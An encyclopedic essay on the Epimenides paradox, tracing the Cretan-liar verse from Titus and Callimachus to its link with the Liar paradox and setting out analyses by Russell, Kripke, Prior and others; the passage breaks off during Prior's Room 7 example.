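# The Epimenides paradox: a Cretan says that all Cretans are liars

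## Who said that all Cretans are liars, and when did it become a logical puzzle?

The Epimenides paradox is a logical puzzle about a Cretan who says that all Cretans are liars. Suppose he means that nothing a Cretan says is ever true. Then his statement cannot be true, because a Cretan made it. It can be false without contradiction if some other statement by a Cretan is true. But if every other statement by a Cretan is false, and his is false too, then nothing a Cretan says is ever true. That is what he said, so his statement is true after all.

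Logicians usually treat the puzzle as a relative of the Liar, the paradox of a sentence such as "This sentence is false", but the two have separate histories. The saying about Cretans began as an insult that arose from a religious quarrel, while the Liar began in the Greek schools of argument. The earliest confirmed text to link the Liar to Epimenides dates from the eighteenth century.

### A verse without a certain author

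Little is known about Epimenides apart from legends. The fullest account comes from Diogenes Laertius, who wrote his lives of the philosophers around AD 200, some eight centuries after the supposed events. He says that Epimenides, who came from Knossos in Crete, went looking for his father's lost sheep, fell asleep in a cave and woke fifty-seven years later. Pausanias says he slept for forty years, and Plutarch says fifty. Diogenes also says that Epimenides later rid Athens of a pestilence, which he dates to 596–593 BC. Aristotle also places Epimenides early in the sixth century, but Plato has him active ten years before the Persian wars, roughly a hundred years later. The biblical scholar Koskenniemi (2011), in *The Famous Liar and the Apostolic Truth*, concludes that historians have only faint traces of one man, or perhaps of several.

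The saying survives in the New Testament's letter to Titus, which carries the apostle Paul's name, though many scholars think a follower wrote it after his death. Its author warns of deceivers in the churches of Crete and quotes a Cretan, a "prophet of their own": "Cretans are always liars, vicious brutes, lazy gluttons." The author adds, "That testimony is true," and tells Titus to rebuke them sharply for this reason.

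The letter's author never names the prophet. Clement of Alexandria, a Christian teacher writing around AD 200, supplied the name Epimenides in passing, while listing the sages of Greece. As Koskenniemi points out, Clement gave no source and did not say that the line came from any work by Epimenides. Jerome, late in the fourth century, was the first to assign it to a particular book, the *Oracles*, but he writes only that people say the verse is there (Latin text in Rothschild 2014, *Paul in Athens*). Epiphanius also credited Epimenides with the line, while John Chrysostom credited the poet Callimachus. Modern commentators have proposed the *Oracles* and a poem on the birth of the gods, but nobody can check because neither survives. Koskenniemi thinks the letter's author probably had Epimenides in mind, but not beyond reasonable doubt. The evidence supports about that much confidence, given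 an eight-hundred-year gap and witnesses who disagree.

Chrysostom had a good reason for his choice, because the opening words of the verse, "Cretans are always liars", also occur in the *Hymn to Zeus* by Callimachus, a Greek poet of the third century BC from Cyrene in North Africa. Callimachus asks whether Zeus was born on Mount Ida in Crete or in Arcadia on the Greek mainland. Reasoning that one side must be lying, he decides against the Cretans because they have built a tomb for Zeus, who lives for ever. The lie is therefore the specific claim that Zeus died and was buried in Crete. That claim was blasphemy, whereas the claim that he was born there offended nobody, and Greek and Roman writers repeatedly cited the tomb as an example of shameless falsehood. Callimachus was not a Cretan, so he was not accusing himself of lying.

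In *The Cretans Always Liars*, Rendel Harris (1906) argued that Callimachus took the line from Epimenides, and that part of the original poem could be recovered. His evidence was a note in the *Garden of Delights*, a Syriac commentary on the Bible, about the passage in Acts where Paul tells the Athenians that in God "we live and move and have our being". According to the note, the Cretans used to say that a wild boar had killed Zeus and that his grave was among them, and Minos, the son of Zeus, composed a eulogy for his father. In it, Minos says that the Cretans, who are always liars, evil beasts and idle bellies, have made a tomb for the god, but that he lives for ever, "for in thee we live and move and have our being". Rendel Harris believed that the note went back to Theodore of Mopsuestia, a Greek-speaking bishop of around AD 400, and that the eulogy came from a lost poem by Epimenides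 on which Callimachus, Titus and Acts all drew. In a 1907 article, he translated the lines back into Greek.

The speaker in the note is Minos, and Epimenides does not appear, which is an obvious difficulty. Rendel Harris offered two explanations. Diogenes Laertius mentions a long poem by Epimenides about Minos and his brother Rhadamanthus, in which Minos might have delivered the speech. Alternatively, a copyist could have confused the name Epimenides in Syriac script with the words for "over him Minos" and dropped it. Both explanations are possible, but neither is evidence that Epimenides wrote the lines. Harris also admitted that the text agrees closely with Callimachus, which weakens his case more than he allowed. The tomb and the undying god are in Callimachus, the full insult is in Titus, and the closing phrase is in Acts, in the verse under discussion. A Christian commentator had all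 three texts to hand and could have combined them. The boar and the eulogy by Minos do not come from these texts, but they belong to the note's introduction rather than the lines of verse.

Scholars remain divided. Rothschild reports that most interpreters hesitate to trace the phrase in Acts to Epimenides, and Max Pohlenz, who explained Paul's speech from Stoic philosophy in 1949, rejected the idea. Rothschild herself defends the link as part of her argument that the author of Acts modelled Paul's visit to Athens on the legends about Epimenides. Koskenniemi considers Epimenides' authorship of the verse speculative and holds that the tradition started from a proverb. There is plenty of evidence for the proverb, at least. Odysseus pretends to be a Cretan when he tells his false stories in the *Odyssey*, and Greek had a verb, "to Cretize", that mostly meant to lie.

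### What "liar" has to mean

Whether the saying poses a logical problem depends on what "liar" means. In everyday speech, a liar is someone who often lies but can still tell the truth, so a Cretan could truthfully say that all Cretans are liars.

The word "always" in the verse suggests something stronger, a person who lies every time he speaks. Even that produces no contradiction, because to lie is to say what one believes to be false in order to deceive, and a liar with mistaken beliefs can say something true by accident. Suppose that Cretans do lie whenever they speak, and that Epimenides wrongly believes some of them are honest but calls them all liars to slander them. His statement is true, but he is still lying because he believes it is false.

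To turn the saying into a puzzle, logicians ignore the intent to deceive and define a liar as someone whose every statement is false. The saying then means "Everything said by a Cretan is false". We call this the Epimenides statement when a Cretan says it. It cannot be true, because if it were, everything said by a Cretan would be false, including the statement itself.

On the strict reading, the letter to Titus therefore endorses a statement that cannot be true. Stephen Read and Paul Vincent Spade observe in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Insolubles* that the prophet's remark alone is just false, but that the endorsement in the next verse gave readers ample opportunity to stumble on the Liar paradox.

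Anthony Thiselton argued in 1994 that the writer of Titus noticed the paradox and was exploiting the fact that a maxim about Cretans changes its force when a Cretan utters it. Koskenniemi accepts this and credits the writer with a sense of humour. He also proposes that the saying began as a proverb, became a logical puzzle when someone put it in a Cretan's mouth, and only then acquired the famous name. The evidence for the middle stage is weak, because the only ancient text he can offer for it is Titus itself. Norton, in *The Liar*, sees no point of logic in the letter, only a warning against liars. The context favours Norton. The writer tells Titus to rebuke people *because* the testimony is true, which would be a strange instruction if he knew that the testimony defeated itself.

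Cook (2021), in *Titus 1,12*, saves the endorsement another way, by reading the verse as an oracle. A prophet passes on a god's words, so their truth depends on the god, not on the prophet's honesty. Cook compares the prophet to Caiaphas, the high priest in John's gospel, who utters a prophecy without meaning to. If the god counts as the speaker and is not a Cretan, the statement does not apply to itself.

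### The Liar without the Cretans

The paradox that logicians call the Liar has a different origin. Its modern form is a *strict liar*, a sentence whose only claim is that it is itself false, such as "This sentence is false." If it is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true, regardless of any other facts, including facts about Crete. In older versions, a speaker says "I am lying". Norton explains that logicians came to prefer the impersonal sentence because it removes the speaker, his motives and the occasion, any of which might offer an easy solution.

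Histories commonly credit the Liar to Eubulides of Miletus, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. The evidence is one sentence in Diogenes Laertius, translated in the notes to Read and Spade's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, *Insolubles*. It lists seven arguments that Eubulides raised, starting with the Liar and including the Heap and the Bald Man. The sentence does not give his wording, and *Insolubles* stresses that it does not make him the inventor. We can therefore reasonably date discussion of the paradox to the fourth century, but we do not know who discovered it.

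The Stoic logician Chrysippus wrote many books on the subject in the third century BC, nearly all of them lost. A fairly clear wording survives in Cicero, who asks whether a man who says that he is lying, and says so truly, is lying or telling the truth. Aulus Gellius asks a similar question in the second century AD, though he may have been thinking of someone who tells a lie and then admits it. Augustine, in *Against the Academicians*, alludes to a slander that is false if true and true if false, but he does not spell out the paradox or mention Epimenides.

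In the Latin Middle Ages the Liar became a regular topic, one of the problems called "insolubles". Adam of Balsham, who taught logic in Paris, asked in 1132 whether a man who says nothing but that he lies is telling the truth, apparently without seeing a difficulty. By about 1200 the English scholar Alexander Neckham was working through the problem in full: if Socrates says only that he lies, his statement is false if it is true, and true if it is false. Treatises on the subject multiplied, and in the early 1320s Thomas Bradwardine could list eight existing solutions before giving his own. The speakers in these examples are usually Socrates and Plato. In John Buridan's version, each says that the other is speaking falsely. The authority behind the debate was Aristotle, who had briefly discussed a man who swears to break an oath and the similar case of someone who lies and tells the truth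 at once.

These authors were churchmen who knew the letter to Titus as scripture, yet Read and Spade, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, know of no medieval writer who remarked on the logical problem in it. Commentators on the verse asked instead why Paul would quote a pagan. The introduction to *Unity, Truth and the Liar*, a volume on the medieval solutions, reports that Epimenides also seems to be absent from ancient treatments of the Liar. The lack of known examples is fairly strong evidence that medieval Latin writers did not discuss the problem, because so many of their treatises survive. It is much weaker evidence for the Arabic and Byzantine traditions, which historians have only begun to study.

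### How the two came together

Nobody knows who first connected Epimenides' statement with the Liar paradox. In *Who First Linked Epimenides to the Semantic Paradoxes?*, the philosopher Chris Pincock (2010) asked whether it was Bertrand Russell, and Jonathan Livengood replied with several earlier examples. The oldest he could confirm was in the 1740 edition of Pierre Bayle's *Historical and Critical Dictionary*, in a passage about "le menteur" (the Liar). The passage is in the entry on Euclid of Megara, who founded the school to which Eubulides belonged.

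The connection dates from 1740 at the latest. Bayle's dictionary first came out in 1697 and Bayle died in 1706, so the passage is a generation older than the 1740 printing unless a later editor added it. Livengood suspected that the 1714 edition also had the passage but had not confirmed this, and it is also unconfirmed for the 1697 edition. Bayle may not have been the first to make the connection. He refers readers to Pierre Gassendi, a French philosopher who died in 1655, for a good explanation of such sophisms. If Gassendi's examples include the Cretan, the date moves back to the middle of the seventeenth century.

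The evidence is firmer for the nineteenth century, because the textbooks can be quoted. Augustus De Morgan, in his *Formal Logic* of 1847, had Epimenides call all Cretans incredible liars and asked, "is he to be believed or not?" Thomas Fowler's textbook of 1869 derived an endless alternation between truth and falsehood from the same story. Charles Sanders Peirce used the example for a different purpose in 1878. He wrote that if ninety-nine Cretans in a hundred are liars, then inferring that Epimenides is one will succeed ninety-nine times in a hundred, but nobody knows how often the reverse inference, from a handful of lying Cretans to Cretans in general, will succeed. Peirce's version contains no paradox, so it shows little more than how familiar the example was. Hermann Lotze's *Logic*, in the English translation of 1884, said that the Liar dates from Epimenides, but there is no ancient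 evidence for this. Norton found that logic books of the period routinely connected the two. These books treated the paradox as one more trap for careless reasoners, and none presented it as a threat to logic itself.

Russell changed that in a 1908 paper on the foundations of mathematics. He put "the Epimenides" at the head of a list of contradictions, and used the list to argue that logic needed new rules about which statements can refer to which. Russell certainly did not invent the link, and Pincock thought it likely that he had read Lotze. Norton, with some caution, traces to Russell the modern conviction that the paradox matters for the foundations of logic. Russell also called it the oldest contradiction of its kind, but the historical evidence is against this, since the first record of any such paradox is some two centuries later than the usual date for Epimenides. He was more careful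 about the logic than De Morgan or Fowler, because he stipulated that all the other statements made by Cretans were lies, a condition that both of them had left out.

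## When is the Cretan's statement paradoxical, and when is it merely false?

Whether there is a contradiction depends on the condition that Russell added. If every statement is either true or false, the Epimenides statement must be false, because if it were true, it would be false along with everything else said by a Cretan.

If the Epimenides statement is false, it follows only that at least one thing said by a Cretan is true. That cannot be the Epimenides statement itself, but it can be some other remark. For example, if a Cretan once said that Crete is an island, he spoke the truth, and the Epimenides statement is false. Its falsehood does not imply its truth, so it can be false without contradiction. The computer scientist Eric Hehner (2016), in *Epimenides, Gödel, Turing*, says that the example "misses the mark" as a self-contradiction. Serény, in *Gödel, Tarski, Church, and the Liar*,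 also calls the statement simply false, but notes that, oddly, logic alone seems to guarantee that another Cretan once told the truth. Alonzo Church raised this point in 1946, according to Futility Closet's *Cretan Trouble* (2011).

### Fowler's mistake and Russell's extra clause

Fowler's textbook of 1869 correctly derives the statement's falsehood from its truth, but makes a mistake in deriving its truth from its falsehood. Fowler argues that if Epimenides is a liar, "what he says is untrue, and consequently, the Cretans are veracious". Epimenides is a Cretan, so he would be truthful too, his statement would be true, and the argument would start again. But it doesn't follow from the statement being untrue that the Cretans are veracious. The denial of "All Cretans are liars" is "Not all Cretans are liars", which is true if even one Cretan is honest. Fowler replaced it with "No Cretan is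 a liar", which is a far stronger claim.

The Philosophers' Magazine still makes this slip when introducing the Liar to general readers, moving straight from the falsehood of "All Cretans are liars" to its truth. The encyclopedia article *Logical Paradoxes* is more careful and derives the contradiction only if Epimenides' neighbours are "sufficiently mendacious". "Sufficiently" has to mean "completely", because if even one of a million other Cretan statements were true, Epimenides' statement would be merely false.

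Russell supplied the missing premise in 1908, when he wrote that Epimenides said that all Cretans were liars, "and all other statements made by Cretans were ...". With that premise, if Epimenides' statement is false, it must also be true, because some Cretan statement must be true and no other can be.

Russell's sentence leaves some doubt about whether its last clause is part of what Epimenides said or Russell's own stipulation about Crete. If Epimenides said it, the clause adds nothing, because one honest Cretan would still make him wrong. Norton seems to read it this way, since he calls the formulation incomplete and points out that some other Cretan may be honest. If Russell is stipulating it, the formulation is complete. This reading is more likely, because Russell was compiling a list of contradictions and this item would not be one without the stipulation. He kept the wording in *The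 Theory of Logical Types*, a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise he wrote with Alfred North Whitehead. The chapter adds that Epimenides' remark must include itself in its own scope. That is true but not enough for a contradiction, since the remark also includes itself when some other Cretan is honest.

The logician Kurt Gödel made much the same point in 1939, in a basic logic course at the University of Notre Dame. In his notes, which Adžić and Došen (2017) edited as *Logic Lectures*, he introduces the Epimenides as the oldest paradox of its kind and immediately remarks, "In the form it is usually presented, it is no paradox." He contrasts it with a man who says "I am lying now" and says nothing else. Like Russell's extra clause, the condition that the man says nothing else rules out any other remark that "lying" might be about.

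### Four things a Cretan might say

We can classify some variants of the Epimenides statement by the same reasoning. In each row of this table, a Cretan makes the statement on the left, and the other columns show how its truth depends on everything else Cretans say.

| A Cretan says | When the other Cretan statements settle it | When they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Everything said by a Cretan is false | At least one other is true: plainly false | All others are false: paradoxical |
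| Everything said by a Cretan is true | At least one other is false: plainly false | All others are true: a truth-teller |
| Something said by a Cretan is false | At least one other is false: plainly true | All others are true: paradoxical |
| Something said by a Cretan is true | At least one other is true: plainly true | All others are false: a truth-teller |

The two statements about falsehood are *contingent liars*, which are paradoxical in some circumstances and have an ordinary truth value in others. The two statements about truth never produce a contradiction, but there can be nothing to determine whether they are true. Suppose a Cretan says that everything said by a Cretan is true, and every other Cretan statement is in fact true. His statement can consistently be true, in which case it has no exception, or false, in which case it is itself the exception. No further fact about Crete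 could favour either answer. His statement has become a *truth-teller*, which in effect says only of itself that it is true.

None of the four claims can be plainly true in some circumstances and plainly false in others. Other Cretans' statements can refute a claim about everything Cretans say, but they can never fully confirm it, because the claim is itself one of the statements it covers. For the same reason, they can confirm a claim about at least one thing Cretans say but never fully refute it. If no other Cretan has ever spoken, the last column applies to all four claims.

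Russell seems to have overlooked the paradoxical case. In *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975), the American philosopher Saul Kripke repeats a story that Russell once asked the philosopher G. E. Moore whether he always told the truth. Moore said no, and Russell considered this Moore's only falsehood. Moore's answer amounts to "Something I say is false". If everything else he said was true, as Russell believed, then the answer was paradoxical and Russell was wrong to call it false. Kripke concedes that the question was really about Moore's sincerity, but this doesn't affect the logical point.

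### How the statement comes to be about itself

A strict liar sentence, such as "This sentence is false", is paradoxical whatever the facts are. Hehner writes it as an equation, L = (L = false), and observes that neither value of L solves it. The Epimenides statement can be treated similarly. If E is the Cretan's statement and O is "All other Cretan statements are false", then E is equivalent to "O, and E is false", because E covers itself as well as the others. When O is false, meaning that some other Cretan statement is true, the only solution is that E is false. When O is true, E is equivalent to "E is false", which has no solution. *Absolute Logic* (2011), which proposes an alternative framework for formal logic, likewise treats the statement as one member of a set of Cretan statements. In the extreme case, the set has no other member and the statement asserts only its own falsehood.

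The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* gives a similar example of a contingent liar: "It is raining, and this sentence is false." The sentence is paradoxical if it is raining and merely false if it is not. Whether the Cretan's statement is paradoxical or merely false depends instead on what other Cretans have said.

The rain example contains the words "this sentence", so a reader can see that it refers to itself. "Everything said by a Cretan is false" has no such phrase, and refers to itself only because a Cretan says it. Callimachus, who was not a Cretan, could have made the same claim with no risk of paradox. It would have been true if all Cretan statements were false, and false otherwise. Someone who finds the sentence on a scrap of papyrus therefore cannot tell from the wording whether it is paradoxical. They would need to know who said it and, if it was a Cretan, what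 all the other Cretans had said.

### Nixon and Jones

Kripke opens his paper with the prophet in Titus, and he too adds the premise that all other Cretan utterances are false. He then shows that the danger extends to remarks that nobody would take for a logician's trick. His main example comes from Watergate, the scandal that had forced President Nixon to resign in 1974. An ordinary citizen, Jones, says:

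*Most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false.*

Nixon, for his part, says:

*Everything Jones says about Watergate is true.*

Suppose this is the only thing Jones has ever said about Watergate, and that Nixon has made eleven statements about it, including his remark about Jones. A majority of Nixon's statements is then at least six.

Suppose that five of Nixon's ten other statements are true and five are false. If Jones is right, then Nixon's remark about him is true, so only five of Nixon's eleven statements are false and Jones is wrong. If Jones is wrong, then Nixon's remark about him is false, so six of the eleven are false and Jones is right. Jones's statement is therefore true if and only if it is false, and the same holds for Nixon's remark about him.

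If seven of the ten statements are false, then at least seven of Nixon's eleven statements are false, regardless of his remark about Jones. Jones is therefore right, and Nixon's remark about him is true. If only three of the ten are false, then at most four of the eleven are, and both men are wrong. The paradox arises only when the ten are evenly split between true and false, and neither speaker need know that they are.

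Jones uses the same words every time. He does not mention himself or his own statement, and people say similar things about politicians every day. Kripke concludes that no test of a sentence's grammar or meaning could pick out the paradoxical ones. In his word, there is no "sieve". A rule strict enough to exclude Jones's sentence would exclude it even when seven of Nixon's statements are false and Jones is plainly right, while a rule that admits the sentence would also admit it when the split is even. The Epimenides statement raises the same difficulty for such rules, but the problem with excluding Jones's remark is clearer because a language should obviously be able to express it.

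Banning all self-reference works no better, and it would also rule out many harmless sentences. Kripke sees no reason not to give the name "Jack" to the sentence "Jack is short", which is then a true sentence about itself. Gödel had earlier given his Notre Dame students the example "Any sentence of the English language contains a verb", which applies to itself without causing any problem. He also found a way to build self-referential sentences using only arithmetic, and Kripke thinks this settles the matter, because it makes such sentences as legitimate as arithmetic.

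Alfred Tarski's approach, from the 1930s, is more systematic. It replaces the word "true" with a series of truth predicates, each of which applies only to sentences at lower levels, so a sentence cannot mean that it is itself false. Tarski designed this for formal languages. Kripke does not dispute his results there but doubts that ordinary speech works this way. Suppose that John Dean, Nixon's former lawyer, says that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon says the same of Dean. Each man means to include the other's remark. If levels are fixed in advance, at most one can succeed, because two sentences cannot each be at a higher level than the other.

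But listeners can often work out who is right. If Dean has said one other true thing about Watergate, Nixon's sweeping remark is false. If all of Nixon's other statements about Watergate are false too, Dean's remark is true. The order in which the two remarks get their truth values depends on what else the men have said, and with a different record Nixon could have been right.

### A sentence without a truth value

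Kripke's alternative uses a single word "true", and the facts determine which sentences have a truth value. The construction begins with sentences that do not mention truth or falsehood, such as "Snow is white". At the next stage, a speaker may call true whatever he can already assert, and false whatever he can already deny. This gives values to sentences about the first batch, then to sentences about those, and so on. A claim that everything in some group is false becomes false as soon as one member turns out true, even if other members still have no value. It becomes true only after every member has turned out false. Once assigned, values never change, and the process eventually reaches what Kripke calls a *fixed point*, where another round adds no new values.

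When some Cretan has said that snow is white, this process makes the Epimenides statement false within a few steps. In the bad case, where every other Cretan statement is false, the Epimenides statement could become true only after every Cretan statement, itself included, had become false, and it could become false only after it had become true. Neither can happen first, so the process ends without giving it a value. The statement falls into a *truth-value gap*, meaning it is neither true nor false. The argument for a contradiction then fails because it starts by assuming that a statement that is not true must be false.

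Declaring the statement false at the outset would not fill the gap. Every Cretan statement would then be false, which is what the statement says, so the next round would make it true. Kripke calls a sentence paradoxical if it has no truth value at any fixed point, however the process starts. The patriotic Cretan's declaration, a truth-teller, also gets no value from the basic process, but it can be declared either true or false at the outset and a fixed point can be reached both ways, so it is not paradoxical. Kripke's definitions therefore give the same results as the last column of the table, and under them, whether the Epimenides statement is paradoxical depends on what Cretans have in fact said.

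Some logicians would find that last consequence hard to accept. In a passage he crossed out of his Notre Dame notes, Gödel objected to calling "The present king of France is bald" meaningless because France has no king. He wrote that whether words make sense should depend on the grammar of the language, not on an empirical fact. The same objection would apply to calling the Epimenides statement meaningless whenever Cretans happened to be dishonest enough. Kripke avoids it by distinguishing whether a sentence is meaningful from whether someone who utters it succeeds in making a statement. For him, a sentence is meaningful if there are definite circumstances in which it would be true or false. The Epimenides sentence meets this condition, but when Cretans are that dishonest, a Cretan who utters it tries to make a statement and fails.

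Treating the Cretan's sentence as neither true nor false creates a new problem. Suppose he says "Nothing said by a Cretan is true" instead of "Everything said by a Cretan is false". If his sentence has no truth value and all other Cretan statements are false, then nothing said by a Cretan is true, which is exactly what he said. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of problem the revenge of the liar. Kripke's construction stays consistent because, within the language, a speaker may deny that a sentence is true only when he could deny the sentence itself. The Cretan's new sentence therefore has no truth value either. An observer outside the language can see that it is not true, but a speaker inside the language cannot say so. Kripke did not claim to have found the definitive solution. He also assigned truth and falsehood to sentences, and noted that he had not investigated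 whether the paradoxes arise for propositions, meaning what people say or think rather than the words they use.

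## How can logic prove that some other Cretan told the truth?

Calling the Epimenides statement false avoids a contradiction, but it implies that some Cretan has made another statement that is true. The American logician Alonzo Church pointed this out in 1946, apparently in a review of Alexandre Koyré's essay *The Liar*, and found it strange. Futility Closet quotes him as saying that "pure logic (so it seems)" had proved the other statement existed, without any information about what else Cretans had said.

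Whether a Cretan ever made another statement that was true seems like a question for historians, yet logic appears to settle it. The logician Arthur Prior argued in *Epimenides the Cretan* (1958) that this is the real paradox. We can easily imagine a Crete where one man says that no Cretan ever says anything true, and this is the only statement any Cretan ever makes. Prior asked how logic could rule that out.

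The philosopher J. L. Mackie, in *What Can We Learn from the Paradoxes?*, traced the discomfort to David Hume's principle that there are no logically necessary connections between distinct events. Most statements can be *true* only if something else has happened, which is unsurprising. But merely making Epimenides' statement seems to require that a Cretan speak truly on some other occasion.

### The policeman and the prisoner

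Prior was answering the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who had asked in *Can the Logic of Indirect Discourse Be Formalised?* (1957) how logic should handle reports of what people say. In their arguments, courts, journalists and historians routinely combine a witness's testimony with claims about whether the witness is truthful. In a hierarchy like Tarski's, testimony and claims about its truth belong to different levels, so these arguments appear to move back and forth between levels. Cohen could not see how a formal system could allow this and still rely on a hierarchy to prevent paradoxes.

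In Cohen's example, a policeman testifies that everything the prisoner says is false, and the prisoner says that something in the policeman's testimony is true. If the policeman is right, then the prisoner's remark is false, so nothing in the policeman's testimony is true, which is a contradiction. The policeman must therefore be wrong, so the prisoner has said something true. Cohen accepted this as a truth of logic.

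Prior had recently sketched a logic without any hierarchy. Cohen observed in a footnote that it could prove the policeman example step by step, but he asked what would prevent a contradiction when somebody says "Something I am now asserting is false". Prior admitted that he owed an answer. He also complained that Cohen had not noticed how odd his own example was. The prisoner has said something true. If it was the remark we know about, then the policeman has said something true as well, and this cannot be his attack on the prisoner, which was false. If it was not that remark, the prisoner has said something else. So at least one of the two men must have said more than we were told, and logic does not reveal which. The argument between Cohen and Prior continued at least until Cohen's *Indirect Speech* (1963), by way of a paper that Cohen called *Why Do Cretans Have to Say So Much?*

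### What a Cretan says and the words he uses

Prior's fullest treatment, in *On a Family of Paradoxes* (1961), depends on how he understood the words "says that". If we report that a Cretan says that Socrates is ill, Prior thought that our report was about Socrates, not about the sentence the Cretan uttered. We form "It is said by a Cretan that Socrates is ill" by putting words in front of "Socrates is ill", just as we form "It is not the case that Socrates is ill", and neither result mentions a sentence. Similarly, someone who fears that Peter is ill is worried about Peter, and need not have put the worry into words.

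Prior could give a simple explanation of truth for propositions, as opposed to sentences. A man who says that snow is white says so truly if snow is white, and falsely if it isn't. Prior's logic has no word "true" that applies to sentences, so Tarski's levels, which restrict such a word, do not apply to it directly. A defender of levels would have to find a reason to restrict "says that" as well.

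### The proof

Prior wrote his proof in Polish notation, which puts the logical symbols in front of what they connect. Bacon, Hawthorne and Uzquiano (2016) restate the result in modern symbols in *Higher-Order Free Logic and the Prior-Kaplan Paradox*. They suspect that philosophers would have recognised the importance of Prior's paper much sooner if he had used modern symbols.

In their version, the letter p stands in the place of a whole sentence. The *propositional quantifiers* ∀p and ∃p mean "for every p" and "for some p". The letter Q stands for any expression that makes a sentence from a sentence, and for now it means "It is said by a Cretan that". The other symbols are ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", and → for "if … then". The Epimenides statement, which we can call L, becomes:

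L = ∀p(Qp → ¬p)

In words: for every p, if a Cretan says that p, then not p. Now suppose that a Cretan says this.

1. **QL.** This is the supposition that a Cretan says that L.
2. **L → (QL → ¬L).** What holds for every p holds for any particular sentence put in place of p. This rule is *universal instantiation*, and here the sentence put in place of p is L itself.
3. **L → ¬L.** Step 1 supplies QL, so we can drop that condition from step 2.
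4. **¬L.** Anything that implies its own negation is false.
5. **∃p(Qp ∧ p).** By step 4, it is not the case that everything said by a Cretan is false. So there is something that a Cretan says and that is true.
6. **∃p(Qp ∧ ¬p).** There is also something that a Cretan says and that is false, because L is an example, by steps 1 and 4.

Steps 5 and 6 follow from the supposition in step 1, which gives *Prior's theorem*:

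QL → (∃p(Qp ∧ p) ∧ ∃p(Qp ∧ ¬p))

If a Cretan says that everything said by a Cretan is false, then Cretans say at least one true thing and at least one false thing. These must be different things, since no proposition is both true and false. Bacon and his co-authors point out that the proof uses only universal instantiation and the ordinary logic of "not", "and" and "if".

The six steps don't depend on Q being about Cretans, or even about speech. The philosopher Peter Geach suggested reading Q as "It is feared by a schizophrenic that". If a schizophrenic fears that nothing feared by a schizophrenic is the case, then at least one other thing feared by a schizophrenic must be the case. Some choices of Q make the theorem trivial. If Q is "It is not the case that", L becomes the truism that whatever is not the case is not the case. QL then denies this truism, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

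Geach also noticed that the same difficulty arises if a Cretan says only that something said by a Cretan is false. If his statement were false, no Cretan would have said anything false, yet he would have. So his statement must be true, and some other statement by a Cretan must be false.

### A forbidden combination

The theorem also means that if Cretans say nothing true, then no Cretan says that everything said by a Cretan is false. A Cretan can make that remark, and it is possible for Cretans to say nothing true, but both cannot happen together. The logic does not ban statements that apply to themselves. Prior was glad of this, because he thought a logic that never let a Cretan make the remark would "put Cretans at an excessive disadvantage beside the rest of mankind".

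He also explained the result in a way that makes it seem almost obvious. If it is a fact that no Cretan ever states a fact, then no Cretan ever states *that* fact.

Prior distinguished between how we know that the Epimenides statement is false and what makes it false. We know it is false because its truth would imply its falsehood. An ordinary counterexample, such as a Cretan's remark that Crete is an island, makes it false. When a Cretan makes the statement, the theorem guarantees that a counterexample exists but does not identify it.

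The theorem does not cover the patriotic Cretan who says that everything said by a Cretan is true. If every other Cretan statement is true, his statement is a truth-teller, so Prior wanted to deny that he could say it. Mackie suggested a law that would have this effect: if Q holds of the proposition that everything of which Q holds is true, then Q holds of some falsehood. But the law fails when Q means "It is the case that", because it is the case that whatever is the case is true, yet no falsehood is the case. Prior concluded that a ban on truth-tellers would need special principles, perhaps ones that apply only to saying, fearing and similar attitudes.

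### Uttering a sentence and saying nothing

Suppose that no other Cretan ever tells the truth, and that Epimenides utters the sentence "All Cretans are liars." Prior's solution was that Epimenides could produce the sounds but would say nothing by them, true or false. Someone who utters "Snow is white" in English normally thereby says that snow is white, but Prior held that this rule has exceptions, depending on the circumstances.

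Prior's solution resembles Kripke's later view that a Cretan in this position tries to make a statement and fails, but it does not need a truth-value gap. In the circumstances described, it is true that nothing said by a Cretan is true, and Callimachus could say so, although no Cretan could. The solution also answers Cohen's question about "Something I am now asserting is false". Someone who utters this and asserts nothing else has asserted nothing.

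The trouble is that logic often does not show who has failed to speak. Prior adapted an example from John Buridan in which four people speak once each, and nobody else speaks:

- A says that one and one are two.
- B says that two and two are four.
- C says that two and two are five.
- D says that exactly as many truths as falsehoods are spoken on this occasion.

If D's statement is true, there are three truths and one falsehood, so it is false. If it is false, there are two truths and two falsehoods, so it is true. At least one of the four must therefore have failed to say what he seemed to say. The proof shows only that the four statements cannot all occur together, not which one fails, though D is the obvious suspect. If B, C and D said what they seemed to say, then A did not say that one and one are two. Prior remarked that, as far as his logic goes, which speaker fails might depend only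 on who speaks first. He would have liked "a little more favouritism", but wondered whether this was a prejudice he had picked up from reading too much *Principia Mathematica*.

The logician Bolesław Sobociński proposed a reason to blame D. He held that D speaks a different language from the other three and counts only truths and falsehoods in theirs, so D's own remark is not counted and is simply false. Prior replied that the story does not mention languages. He accepted that some languages cannot describe what is said in them, but saw no reason to think this is true of every language. Anyone who asserts it of every language is also describing what can be said in his own, which he claims nobody can do.

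Prior accepted this consequence. In another of his examples, he says that either his present statement or Tarski's next one is false, but not both. Tarski then says only that snow is white. Since snow is white, Prior's statement is true if it is false, and false if it is true. So one of the two men has said nothing, and it may be Tarski. This is hard to believe. A rule under which one person's remark might stop another from saying that snow is white does not fit what we ordinarily mean by "saying".

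Michael Dummett, a British philosopher, objected to the distinction between uttering and saying. Q can be any expression that makes a sentence from a sentence, so it can mean "Epimenides utters words which conventionally signify in his language that", and the theorem then applies to the utterance itself. Dummett used the modest version of the statement, in which Epimenides' words signify that somebody has uttered words signifying something false. It follows that Epimenides cannot even utter his words unless somebody has uttered other words that signify something false. Yet surely anyone with a voice can utter them. Prior suspected that the answer was that conventions do not infallibly make words signify anything. This blocks the objection, but it has a serious drawback, because even what words signify can then depend on what other people happen to have said.

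### The man in Room 7

Prior described a harder case, in which nobody speaks. Just before six o'clock, Mr X walks down a corridor with Mr Y, whom he considers a complete idiot, and they enter adjacent rooms. Mr X believes that he is in Room 8 and that Mr Y is in Room 7. In fact Mr Y is in Room 6, and Mr X is alone in Room 7. At exactly six o'clock, Mr X thinks that nothing anybody is thinking in Room 7 at six o'clock is true.

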